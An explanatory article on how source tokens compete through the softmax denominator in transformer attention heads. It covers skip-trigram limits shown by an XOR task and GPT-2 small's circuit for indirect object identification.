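# How source tokens compete for attention through the softmax denominator

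## How attention weights share one denominator

Transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all large language models, use attention to move information between positions in a text. Each transformer contains many small units called attention heads. At each position, a head assigns a weight to every token it can access. It computes these weights with a function called the softmax, which turns each token's score into a positive number and divides it by the sum of all those numbers, so the weights add up to one. Because all the tokens share that denominator, a token's weight can fall even when its own score stays the same, either because another token's score rose or because more tokens were added. Researchers usually call this competition between tokens.

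Some heads rely on this competition to perform their computation. The competition also complicates any explanation that considers tokens one at a time, and researchers often suspect it as the cause when a model with a very long input fails to use the one relevant passage.

### From text to the next token

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer with vectors of 512 numbers and stacks of six layers. Later models are much bigger. GPT-3, for example, has 96 layers.

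In a typical language model, each layer has a set of attention heads and a feed-forward network (an "MLP") that works on each position separately. Each part reads the vector at a position and adds its result to that vector rather than overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added at that position.

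After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get one number for each token in its vocabulary. These numbers are the next-token logits, and a softmax turns them into probabilities. That softmax is separate from the ones inside the attention heads, although the formula is the same.

Attention heads are the only parts of the model that carry information from one position to another. To complete "The capital of France is", the model has to get information about "France" to the position of "is", where it computes the logits for the next token. "France" is a source token and "is" is the destination token. In a model that predicts the next token, a head can read only from the destination's own position and earlier ones. Vaswani and colleagues enforced this by setting the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, so that their exponentials are zero.

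### Scores, weights and output

Take one head and one destination token. The head multiplies the destination's residual stream vector by a learned matrix to get a query, $q$. It multiplies the vector of each source token $i$ by two other learned matrices to get a key, $k_i$, and a value vector, $v_i$. Everything else follows from these:

$$s_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad Z = \sum_j e^{s_j}, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{Z}, \qquad z = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

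The attention score $s_i$ is the dot product of the query and key, divided by the square root of their dimension $d$. The dot product is large when the two vectors point the same way. $Z$ is the softmax denominator, and the attention weight $a_i$ is source token $i$'s share of $Z$. The vector $z$ is the average of the value vectors, weighted by the $a_i$. The head multiplies $z$ by one more matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at the destination.

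Dividing by the square root of $d$ controls how strongly differences between scores affect the weights. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the components of query and key are independent with variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$. Their heads had $d = 64$, so a typical raw score would be around 8 in size, and a gap of 8 between two scores makes one weight about 3,000 times the other. After the division, a typical gap is nearer 1, which makes the ratio 2.7. They suspected that without the division, the softmax would operate in regions where its gradients are extremely small and training would suffer.

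Each head has a separate $Z$ for each destination token, so source tokens compete for one head's attention at one position. Each head adds its output to the residual stream, so heads do not compete with each other in this way.

Adding the same constant to all the scores leaves the attention weights unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential and the denominator by the same factor. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, list this among the softmax's basic properties. The weights therefore depend only on differences between scores, and a head cannot reduce the weights of all its source tokens together. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) treats this as a defect when no token in the context deserves much attention, and *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) notes in a proof that the total weight on the tokens is still one after every score is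 lowered jointly.

A weighted average also stays within the range of the values it averages. Richter and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage*, describe the output $z$ as confined to the convex hull of the value vectors, the smallest convex region that contains them all.

Attention weights don't have to share a denominator. *Hyperbolic Attention Networks* (2018) tried computing them with a sigmoid as well as a softmax. A sigmoid weight depends only on that token's score. The motivation was that in some tasks, such as answering questions about images, there is no good reason for the entities to compete.

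### What one score does to the other weights

Suppose the score of token $j$ rises slightly. The denominator grows at the rate $e^{s_j}$. For any other token $i$ the numerator stays put, so the quotient rule gives

$$\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial s_j} = -\frac{e^{s_i} e^{s_j}}{Z^2} = -a_i a_j .$$

For token $j$ the numerator grows too, which adds $a_j$ and gives $a_j(1 - a_j)$. Martins and Astudillo write both cases as one formula, in which $\mathbf{1}[i=j]$ is 1 when $i$ and $j$ are the same token and 0 otherwise:

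$$\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial s_j} = a_i\,(\mathbf{1}[i=j] - a_j)$$

Every other token loses weight in proportion to the weight it has. A token with ten times the weight of another loses ten times as much, and the losses add up to exactly what token $j$ gains.

Multiplying each change in weight by the token's value vector and summing gives the effect on the output, $a_j(v_j - z)$. Raising a score pulls the output towards that token's value vector and away from the current average. If the two are equal, the output doesn't change. The backward pass in training uses the same expression. *FlashBoB* (Givans, Crawshaw and Liu, 2026) gives the gradient for a score as the token's weight times the difference between a term for its own value and the weighted mean of those terms over the row.

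The other fact is simpler. Divide one weight by another and the denominator cancels:

$$\frac{a_i}{a_k} = \frac{e^{s_i}/Z}{e^{s_k}/Z} = e^{s_i - s_k}$$

The ratio between two attention weights depends only on their two scores. It stays the same when other tokens' scores change or when other tokens are added or removed. Choice theory has the same rule for the odds between two options, called "independence from irrelevant alternatives". The ratio rule holds for score changes of any size, whereas the derivative is accurate only for small ones.

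Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, the denominator is 11.11, and the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the second score rises to 3, its exponential becomes 20.09 and the denominator becomes 28.47. The first token's weight then drops to 0.26, even though its own score is still 2, and the third token's weight drops to 0.035. Both weights are multiplied by 0.39, so the first is still 7.4 times the third. Linear extrapolation from the derivative at the original scores would have given a first weight of 0.34 instead of 0.26.

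Lowering the first token's own score to about 0.26, while leaving the other two scores alone, also brings its weight down to 0.26. (The score and the weight are the same number by coincidence.) The table compares the two methods and includes the output for one-number value vectors of 1, 0 and −1.

| Case | First weight | Second weight | Third weight | First ÷ third | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
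| Scores 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 7.4 | 0.58 |
| Second score raised to 3 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.035 | 7.4 | 0.22 |
| First score lowered to 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 1.3 | 0.06 |

The first token's weight alone does not distinguish the last two rows, but the third token's weight fell by more than half in one and more than doubled in the other, and the outputs differ. The ratios between the weights show why a token's weight fell. If it fell relative to all the others, the token's own score fell relative to theirs. If it kept the same ratio to most of the others but fell relative to one, that one's score rose.

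Removing a token is also ambiguous. Dropping the second token from the sum after the softmax leaves the other weights at 0.67 and 0.09, which no longer add up to one. Removing it before the softmax rescales them to 0.88 and 0.12. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and State, 2026) compared the two methods in trained models by keeping only the most heavily weighted tokens at every head, layer and position. Rescaling the remaining weights to add up to one could substantially reduce the number of tokens a model needed to stay close to its normal performance, though the size of the reduction depended on the model and on the tolerance. This is consistent with the algebra. Without rescaling, the error in a head's output is the discarded weight times the average value vector of the discarded tokens. With rescaling, it is the discarded weight times the *difference*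 between that average and the average of the kept tokens, which can be small even when the discarded weight is large.

All of this holds exactly for one head and one destination token when the scores are fixed. In a whole model, the scores can change too. Changing a word early in the text alters what earlier layers write at later positions, which changes the keys and queries there. The ratio between two unchanged tokens' attention weights may then shift because their scores changed before the softmax was applied.

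### The QK and OV circuits, and frozen attention

Elhage and colleagues rewrote the attention head's equations so they could reverse-engineer small transformers from their weights. Let $x_i$ and $x_t$ be the residual stream vectors of source token $i$ and the destination token, and let $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ be the query, key, value and output matrices. The score is $x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_i$, up to scaling, and the head adds $\sum_i a_i W_O W_V\, x_i$ to the residual stream.

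The query and key matrices act only through their product, as do the output and value matrices. The first product is the core of the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and the second is the core of the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes, given where it attends. In a one-layer model without MLPs, Elhage and colleagues could trace both circuits from tokens to tokens, so that each becomes a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. With about 50,000 tokens, each table has some 2.5 billion entries, but every entry has a plain meaning.

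The softmax is applied between the QK and OV circuits. A QK entry scores one source token for one destination token, but the attention weight depends on the scores of all the source tokens, so a high QK entry does not necessarily mean a high weight. Elhage and colleagues note this in a footnote and also warn that QK entries for different destination tokens are not comparable. One reason is that the softmax is shift-invariant, so adding a constant to all of one destination token's scores would change the table but not the head's behaviour.

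They got around the softmax by holding its result fixed. One can run the model twice on the same text, recording every attention weight on the first run and using those weights as constants on the second, in place of the ones the heads would compute. With $a_i$ constant, the sum above is linear in the vectors $x_i$, so each source token adds its own term, which doesn't depend on any other token. In an attention-only model, leaving aside the rescaling done by layer normalization, even the logits become a linear function of the tokens. An ordinary transformer also has MLPs, which are not linear, so fixing the weights makes only its attention heads linear.

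Frozen attention treats the attention weights as constants, which is a reasonable tradeoff. Linear functions can be split into parts and studied one part at a time, which allowed Elhage and colleagues to describe one-layer models as collections of "skip-trigrams", rules that each link a source token, a destination token and a next token. The decomposition is exact for the text that produced the weights. But holding the weights fixed sets the derivative $a_i(\mathbf{1}[i=j] - a_j)$ to zero, so a token's weight times its value vector leaves out that token's effect on the other tokens' weights.

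### Dilution and outranking

Suppose one source token holds the answer to a question and the rest are distractors. The token with the answer can get little weight in two ways.

The shared denominator can cause attention dilution. If the needed token scores 5 points above every distractor, it has 148 times the weight of any one of them. It gets 0.94 of the head's attention when there are 10 distractors, but 0.13 when there are 1,000, because the distractors' exponentials add up in the denominator.

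The other is outranking, where a distractor scores higher than the needed token. Even in a context of only two tokens, a distractor that scores one point higher limits the needed token's weight to 0.27.

Diluted and outranked tokens respond in opposite ways to sharpening, which means multiplying all the scores by a constant above one. *A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics* (2026) describes sharpening as lowering a temperature that divides the scores, which makes the softmax favour the largest score more. Doubling every score raises the needed token's weight from 0.13 to 0.96 in the diluted case with 1,000 distractors, but lowers it from 0.27 to 0.12 in the outranked case. Martins and Astudillo note that in the limit all the weight goes to the token with the highest score. An outranked token therefore gets none, and only a change in the order of the scores can help it,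 which has to come from the queries and keys.

In trained models, a token's attention weight and its rank tend to fall together as the context grows. Mudarisov and colleagues tested four models on BABILong, a benchmark that places facts within long stretches of background text. They kept one supporting fact fixed and increased the background from zero to about 4,000 tokens. As the background grew, the supporting fact's tokens received less total attention, ranked lower, and appeared less often among the 64 most heavily weighted tokens.

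As the text got longer, each background token became less likely to outrank a supporting token, but there were so many more background tokens that the supporting token still fell in rank. With invented figures, if 5% of 100 background tokens outrank the supporting token, 5 tokens rank above it, and if 1% of 4,000 do, 40 rank above it.

All four models' loss on the answers also rose from the shortest condition to the longest. The measurements do not separate the effect of dilution on that rise from the effect of outranking, and a drop in rank did not always have the same effect. In the Qwen model, the supporting tokens fell in rank as they did in the other models, but the number of tokens it had to keep to preserve its answers changed only slightly, and not steadily, as text was added.

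## A four-string task that independent token rules cannot solve

Elhage and colleagues used the term "skip-trigram" for a rule in which an earlier token X raises or lowers the logit of a next token Z when the current token is Y. In "keep … in → mind", for example, an earlier "keep" makes "mind" more likely after "in". Another rule from their models is "Israel … K → nes", which helps spell "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament.

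Each rule combines the QK entry for X and Y with the OV entry for X and Z, which is X's effect on Z if X receives all of the head's attention. Because the OV entry doesn't depend on Y, a head can't implement an arbitrary set of triplets. If it promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues called these extra rules bugs and saw them often.

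"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021) claimed that a one-layer attention-only transformer is an ensemble of skip-trigram models and a bigram model, which predicts the next token from the current one alone. It said that in this form "all parameters are contextualized and understandable", much as one might understand the weights of a giant linear regression.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, took this as a mathematical claim and used a four-string task to show that it is false. If it were true, one could replace the attention layer with a list of skip-trigrams, look up every rule that applies to a text, and add up their effects.

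### Why adding up the rules fails

The strings are ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. Each letter is a token, and the model has to predict the fourth letter from the first three. After A, a C means T and a D means F. After B, these are reversed. This rule is exclusive-or (XOR), the standard example of a function that no linear classifier can compute.

Suppose the model only adds up skip-trigrams. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the amounts that the first letter adds to the logit of T minus the logit of F, and let $h_C$ and $h_D$ be the amounts from the second letter. Everything that is the same in all four strings, including the bigram rule for Q, goes into a constant $c$. To get the strings right, the model needs

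$$c + g_A + h_C > 0, \qquad c + g_B + h_D > 0,$$
$$c + g_A + h_D < 0, \qquad c + g_B + h_C < 0.$$

Adding the two inequalities in the top line gives a left side of $2c + g_A + g_B + h_C + h_D$. Adding the two in the bottom line gives the same left side. This sum would have to be both positive and negative, so no choice of numbers satisfies all four inequalities.

Rules that also specify a position don't help, since each letter appears in only one place. Independent token rules fail because no single letter carries any information about the answer. Half of the strings with an A end in T, and so do half of the strings with a C. An additive model can get at most three of the four strings right, and if it minimises the usual training loss, it gives T and F equal probability for every string.

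### Two heads that solve it

Shlegeris's solution uses two heads, which we can call the B head and the A head. If B is present, the B head attends to it and writes nothing. If B is absent, the B head attends to C or D and writes the answer that is correct after A. The A head does the same with A and B swapped.

Shlegeris used scores of 100,000, 0 and −100,000, which make the weights almost exactly 0 or 1. Scores of 5, 0 and −5 also work and leave the competition visible. In this table, "writes" means the change a head makes to the T-minus-F logit when the source token gets all of the head's attention from Q.

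| Source token | Score in B head | B head writes | Score in A head | A head writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| C | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| D | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Q | −5 | 0 | −5 | 0 |

On the text ACQ, the exponentials of the B head's three scores are 0.0067, 1 and 0.0067, so the denominator is 1.013 and C gets a weight of 0.987. On BCQ, C's score is still 0, but the first exponential is 148.4, which raises the denominator to 149.4 and lowers C's weight to 0.007.

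| Text | C or D's weight in B head | C or D's weight in A head | B head's output | A head's output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACQ | 0.987 | 0.007 | +0.987 | −0.007 | +0.98 (T) |
| ADQ | 0.987 | 0.007 | −0.987 | +0.007 | −0.98 (F) |
| BCQ | 0.007 | 0.987 | +0.007 | −0.987 | −0.98 (F) |
| BDQ | 0.007 | 0.987 | −0.007 | +0.987 | +0.98 (T) |

All four signs are correct. Multiplying both heads' outputs by ten gives the right letter over 99.99% of the two letters' combined probability.

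B's value vector has no effect on the answer in either head. B matters only because its exponential is in the denominator. If we froze the attention weights on BCQ, we would correctly find that B adds nothing to the sum that forms the B head's output, but we would miss that B makes this output small by increasing the denominator.

### Why one head is not enough

A sum of skip-trigrams can't reproduce the output of even the B head alone. Changing D to C raises that output by 1.97 after A but only by 0.013 after B, whereas in a sum the two changes would be equal. A single head still can't get all four signs right.

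In *How many attention heads do you need to do XOR?*, Karthik Viswanathan (2026) traced this to the numerator. A head's effect on the T-minus-F logit is a fraction whose denominator is always positive, so the numerator determines its sign. The numerator is a sum with one term per source token, so the contradiction from the four inequalities still applies. Adding a constant to the fraction doesn't help, because this adds the constant times the denominator to the numerator, which is another sum of one-token terms. Two heads can avoid the contradiction because they have different denominators. Putting the two fractions over a common denominator multiplies terms from one head by terms from the other, which produces terms that depend on two tokens at once.

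The parity of $k$ bits is whether the number of ones is odd, which for two bits is XOR. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) proved in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* that $k$ heads in one layer can compute parity but $k-1$ cannot, however large the vectors and however precise the numbers. With $k-1$ heads, clearing the denominators leaves products of $k-1$ factors. Each factor depends on at most one bit, so every product omits at least one of the $k$ bits. Flipping an omitted bit changes the parity but not the product, so the product has no correlation with parity.

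Allowing longer rules does not solve the problem in general. A "skip-quadgram" that depends on two earlier tokens would solve the four-string task, but no sum of rules that each depend on fewer than $k$ earlier tokens can compute $k$-bit parity. So for any fixed rule length, there is a parity task that these rules cannot solve but a one-layer transformer with enough heads can.

The counts assume that the model reads the answer linearly from the summed head outputs. In *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, Hsu and Xu (2026) replaced the linear readout with a polynomial and found that the polynomial's degree times the number of heads must be at least $k$. A quadratic readout of one head is therefore enough for XOR. The second head may be unnecessary in an ordinary transformer, because nonlinear MLPs follow the attention heads.

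There is some evidence of the same division of labour in a trained model. Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) took up the problem in *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* because, in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, a linear probe could recover parity only weakly from any one head's output but almost perfectly from the heads' combined output. The AI model GPT-5.6 Sol derived their theorems, and the proof checker Lean verified them. The theorems include the same count for parity and show that one head with a linear readout computes only linear threshold functions.

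### A score depends on its competitors

Shlegeris's broader objection was to the word "understandable". In his view, you understand a parameter if you can tell what role it plays without learning more about the other parameters or the data. The B head's score for C fails this test, because a score of 0 gives C nearly all the attention or nearly none, depending on whether B is in the text.

He also gave an example closer to real language, a hypothetical head that attends to nouns in news articles and promotes related nouns. Those associations would be unhelpful in a Python file, even if the same nouns appear there. The head could turn off in code by attending strongly to Python keywords and writing nothing. Someone who read only its noun rules from the weights would miss this.

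Suppose a noun scores 4 and twenty other words each score 0. The noun gets 0.73 of the attention. Add one Python keyword that scores 9, and the noun's weight falls to 0.007. Shlegeris said only that he wouldn't rule this out without evidence, and didn't claim that any model works this way. Many heads in trained models do give much of their attention to an attention sink, usually the first token, which contributes little to the output.

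Competing tokens also determine how much repeating a token increases a rule's effect. Suppose the only tokens that matter are X, with a score of 0, and a start-of-text token with a score of 6. One copy of X gets a weight of 0.0025 and two copies together get 0.0049, so the rule's effect almost doubles. If we swap the scores, one copy gets 0.9975 and two get 0.9988, so the second copy makes almost no difference. The OV entry for X is the same in both cases.

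### Skip-trigrams as competing proteins

Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, replied that skip-trigrams within a head compete, and that "independent" in the phrase "independent skip-trigram models" describes the heads. He had known about the competition but hadn't realised that it could produce behaviour like the four-string example, which he called clarifying.

He defended skip-trigrams by analogy with molecular biology. Proteins have a propensity to bind to other proteins, called binding affinity. A protein with a much higher affinity for a site than another can block the other from binding there. Biologists still describe proteins by their affinities, while remembering that blocking can occur. In the same way, a QK entry describes a head's propensity to apply a skip-trigram, and the competition is a second-order interaction between the rules.

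The algebra supports him further than the analogy might suggest. When molecules compete for one site, each occupies it for a share of time equal to its concentration times its affinity, divided by one plus the sum of those products for all the competitors. This is nearly the softmax, with the number of copies of a token as the concentration. The added one in the denominator represents an empty site. A head has no empty state, so it needs something like B or a Python keyword to attend to when it should write nothing. In a one-layer model, ignoring position, two QK entries for the same current token also set the ratio between the two source tokens' weights in every text. The tables are complete, so anyone with the ten scores and ten effects in the four-string example can work out the model's answer to any text made from those letters.

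So Olah can still use skip-trigrams as the units, as long as nobody simply adds them up. But the comparison with a linear regression fails if it means that each rule has the same effect wherever it applies.

### Reading weights without the data

The two still disagree about how far anyone can understand a model from its weights without looking at the texts it processes. Shlegeris is sceptical of approaches that leave out the input distribution. The B head illustrates why, because whether it computes something nonlinear depends on which tokens occur together. If the training texts never contained B, the head's tables could be exactly the same, but in practice it would apply two ordinary skip-trigrams, C … Q → T and D … Q → F.

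Olah agrees that researchers should use the data, but he worries more about explanations that hold only on a narrow set of texts. He distinguishes a "global story", such as a table of binding affinities, from an "on-distribution story", such as a list of which proteins block which in practice. The list is shorter and shows what usually matters. The table takes more work to use, but it can predict what an unusual combination will do. Olah values this because his main concern is whether models will be safe in situations unlike those researchers have studied. He recalls looking only at arithmetic expressions to study how language models do arithmetic. He quickly found patterns, but they did not hold on the full training distribution, where the same components often did mainly other things.

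These positions are closer than they first look. Olah suggests that a global account could be combined with a particular distribution to work out which rules block which others on it. Elhage and colleagues also warned that reading the weights has the usual difficulties of regression with correlated inputs. For example, a head may have zero weight for a token because another head already does the same job. The main question seems to be the practical one of how much of a head's behaviour depends on competition that someone reading the largest entries would miss.

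*Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (2024) extracts skip-trigrams and longer patterns from the weights of large language models without running the models on any text. Because the method uses single query-key products in isolation, it can't show which other tokens would outcompete a given source token for attention. It may still be good enough for a sketch of what a model has learned, which is how the paper presents it.

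### How well the rules fit trained models

There is good evidence that trained one-layer models contain skip-trigrams. Elhage and colleagues found many readable ones among the largest entries in their tables. Most were forms of copying, in which a head attends to an earlier token and makes that same token more likely to come next. They also found that 10 of 12 heads were significantly copying, by a summary measure based on eigenvalues. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) looked for rules that predict a quotation mark in a single-layer model trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. In one head, 99 of the top 100 weights fitted one pattern: a verb such as "say" or "whisper", then a comma or colon, then the quotation mark.

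Lists of the largest entries don't measure how much of a model's behaviour the rules explain, or how often one rule suppresses another on real text. Some participants in REMIX, a Redwood research programme, tried to measure this. Shlegeris summarised their result by saying that the model's behaviour was "somewhat but not excellently described" by bigrams and skip-trigrams, but he gave no figure. He had no view on whether the approximation is useful in practice.

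Small models learn to use competition when trained on suitable tasks. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a one-layer model that needed two heads to choose correctly between two names. In another toy task, a one-layer model with two heads had to report which pair of signal tokens, numbered 1 to 4, appeared in its input. One head learned to attend to 1 if it was present, otherwise to 4, then 3, then 2. The other learned the reverse order. The first head attended to 4 only when 1 was absent, so it then promoted every pair that included 4 except the pair of 4 and 1. Its output thus reflected the absence of 1 as well as the presence of 4. The task did not require this, since a single head of dimension four or more could have solved it by attending equally to all the signal tokens and adding up their effects.

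## How GPT-2 small suppresses the wrong name

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". A model that copied names from earlier in the text would tend to pick "John", which appears twice. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, nearly always prefers "Mary". It learned this by predicting ordinary text, without any training specific to the task.

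In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out which heads are responsible. They called the task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's.

Over 100,000 prompts, the mean logit difference between the right name and the wrong one was 3.56. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The right name was more likely than the wrong one in 99.3% of prompts, but its mean probability was only 49%, because most of the remaining probability went to words other than the two names.

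### From the repeated name to the answer

Wang and colleagues use "circuit" for a subset of a model's components that accounts for most of the model's performance on a task. Their circuit has 26 heads, and they describe it as finding the names, dropping any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. The three main groups of heads match these steps.

The duplicate-token heads at the second "John" attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. The induction heads provide much the same information in two steps. A head in an earlier layer marks "went" as the word that followed "John", and the induction heads then match the second "John" to that mark.

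The four S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") work at the final word, "to". They attend mainly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and copy the information about the repeated name from there to the final position.

The three name movers also work at "to", one or more layers later. They attend to the names and copy them to the output. On average, they give the right name an attention weight of 0.59.

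Wang and colleagues tested the copying separately. They took the residual stream vector of a name from just after the first layer's MLP and multiplied it by a name mover's OV matrix, as if the head attended only to that name. The name was among the five tokens with the highest resulting logits in over 95% of cases for each of the three name movers, compared with under 20% for an average head. On real prompts, the more attention a name mover gave to a name, the more it added to that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81.

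### Path patching

To find these heads, Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards. A simple way to test a head is to replace its output and see how the answer changes. But a head can affect the answer directly or by changing what later heads do, and this test mixes the two. They therefore developed path patching, which tests one connection at a time. It works like this:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". Record what every head writes in both runs.
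2. Run the original prompt again, but replace one head's output with its output from the altered prompt. Hold all the other heads' outputs at their original values and let the MLPs respond. Record what now arrives at the receiver, which can be the logits or a later head's query, key or value.
3. Run the original prompt a last time, replacing only the receiver's input with the recorded one. Everything after the receiver responds as usual.

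If the logit difference drops a lot, the connection matters.

With the logits as the receiver, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 caused large drops. (The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.) These three heads are the name movers. Wang and colleagues then looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries. They focused on queries because the name movers' values seemed to be plain copies, and "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to contain much about the task. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 stood out. When they patched all four connections at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

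The S-inhibition heads affect the answer mostly by changing the name movers' queries, and a query affects only the attention weights. An analysis that freezes those weights would miss this effect. Path patching detects it because the name movers recompute their weights in the last run.

### Lower scores first, then a new division of attention

The S-inhibition heads change the name movers' query, which lowers the scores of the "John" tokens. This shrinks the softmax denominator, so "Mary" gets a larger share of the attention without any change in its own score.

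Suppose a name mover gives each of the three name tokens a score of 3 and gives twelve other tokens a score of 0. "Mary" gets a weight of 0.28 and the two "John" tokens get 0.56 between them, so a head that copies names in proportion to their weights would favour "John". If the query changes so that both "John" tokens score 0 and the other scores stay the same, the weight of "Mary" rises to 0.59 and the combined weight of the "John" tokens falls to 0.06, so the head would favour "Mary". These scores are only illustrative, so the match with the measured average of 0.59 is a coincidence.

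About a third of that swing comes from the shared denominator. If the denominator had stayed at its old value, the "John" tokens would still have lost nearly all their weight, but "Mary" would have stayed at 0.28 and led by only 0.25.

The "John" tokens lose 0.50 of the attention weight. "Mary" gains 0.31 of that and the twelve other tokens gain 0.19, because each remaining token gains in proportion to the weight it already had. Inhibiting "John" raises the weight on "Mary" this much only because "Mary" already had the most weight of the remaining tokens.

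It is harder to show that GPT-2 lowers the score of "John" rather than raising the score of "Mary". Both would change the ratio between the two names, and Wang and colleagues reported the attention weights on the names, which can't separate them. One would have to compare each name with a neutral word such as "store". But there is indirect evidence from what the S-inhibition heads write. Wang and colleagues found two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for where it first occurred. They altered each signal by taking the S-inhibition heads' outputs from other prompts, and measured the logit difference:

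| Signal for the repeated name | Original position signal | Swapped position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The position signal has a larger effect than the name signal, and the two effects roughly add up. When both signals point to the wrong token, the model prefers "John" about as strongly as it normally prefers "Mary". The name signal seems to lower the score of "John", since a signal that contains only "John" could hardly raise the score of "Mary" in particular. The position signal could either lower the score of "John" or raise the score of "Mary", because with only two names to choose from, avoiding the second name and attending to the first have the same result.

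Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, confirmed that this information reaches name mover 9.9 through its query. They split each S-inhibition head's OV matrix into components that each write along only one line in the residual stream. One or two components in each head accounted for most of the connection to the name mover. Deleting the strongest component of a single head generally reduced the name mover's preference for the right name by 7–14%, although deleting head 7.3's made little difference.

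Manually replacing head 8.10's output with a point on its line also moved the name mover's attention to the first or second name, depending on the direction along the line. This worked regardless of which name was correct, so at least this component carries a position.

The same heads seem to have a more general role. Merullo and colleagues found them active in ordinary text, in lists and other places where repetition would be wrong. They also gave GPT-2 small a list of objects, followed by the same list with one object missing, and asked for the missing one. One line was not enough to pick out each object in this task, which required components from three heads. With three objects, setting these components by hand to point to the right object raised accuracy from 64% to 86%. With around ten objects, the regions that pointed to different objects became small and fragmented, which may be part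 of why the model does badly on long lists.

### A one-layer model that can't switch

The name movers can switch between "Mary" and "John" because earlier layers change their query. Adhikari's model has only one layer, with two heads, no MLPs and no layer normalization, yet it learned to answer every prompt correctly in a symbolic version of the task with six names. Each prompt consists of a start token, two names, one of those names again, and a marker token. For "John Mary John", the correct answer is "Mary".

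The model makes its prediction at the marker, which is the same token in the same position in every prompt, so each head's query there never changes. Each key depends only on its token and position, so "John" in first place and "Mary" in second place keep the same scores whether the third name is "John" or "Mary". By the constant-ratio rule, the ratio between their weights is also the same in both prompts. The third name can take weight from both of them, but it can't change which of them gets more.

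Adhikari reports that the second head does something like this switch. It attends to the third name and to whichever of the first two names differs from it. This model can't switch that way for a fixed pair of names, but a map of attention averaged over many names could still appear to show the switch. Suppose "John" scores 2 and "Mary" scores 0 in every position, and only the names matter. When the third name repeats the first, the first name gets an attention weight of 0.29 and the second gets 0.43, averaged over both orders of the first two names. When the third repeats the second, the two numbers swap. In every prompt, though, "John" has 7.4 times the weight of "Mary" among the first two names. The average shifts because a high-scoring name takes weight from its own earlier occurrence when it appears again.

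The model can do the task without a switch by adding the first two names and subtracting the third. The repeated name cancels out, leaving the other one.

Constant attention weights are enough for this. On average, Adhikari's first head splits its attention about equally between the first two names, while the second head puts about half its attention on the third name and nearly a quarter on each of the others. Suppose these averages applied to every prompt, and the first head copied names while the second subtracted them with the same strength. The right name would get 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, the repeated name would get 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, and the four absent names would get 0. Adhikari's measurements broadly fit this calculation. The first head's output aligns best with the sum of the two names and the second head's with the right name minus the wrong one, although the second head's OV matrix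 is not a pure subtraction.

This also explains why one head isn't enough. A head applies the same OV matrix at every position, so it can't add a name at the first position and subtract it at the third.

Adhikari compares the result to Shlegeris's argument, saying that skip-trigrams can't solve the task. This is true only of rules that ignore position. If the rules treat all names alike, each occurrence of a name must raise its logit for the name to beat absent ones, so the name that occurs twice wins. Rules that include position can avoid this problem by lowering the logit of a name in third place, though this solution isn't available in the four-string task. The perfect score on the name task is therefore not evidence of competition. A version trained without position embeddings reached about 70%. Competition might have contributed to that, but Adhikari's experiments don't settle whether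 it did.

Adhikari also trained a two-layer model with one head per layer, which is closer to GPT-2. Removing the first layer's output from the second layer's queries cut accuracy by about 100%, so this model does rely on the first layer to set the query.

### Heads that push against "Mary"

GPT-2 small has two more heads that suppress names, 10.7 and 11.10, but they do it differently and in this task they suppress the *right* name. Like the name movers, they attend to names, but they write in the opposite direction, so attending to "Mary" lowers the logit of "Mary". Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers. The S-inhibition heads reduce how much attention "John" gets in another head. The negative name movers subtract from a logit, and this subtraction does not hand anything to the other name's logit. (Only the final softmax over the vocabulary turns a lower logit for one word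 into more probability for the others.)

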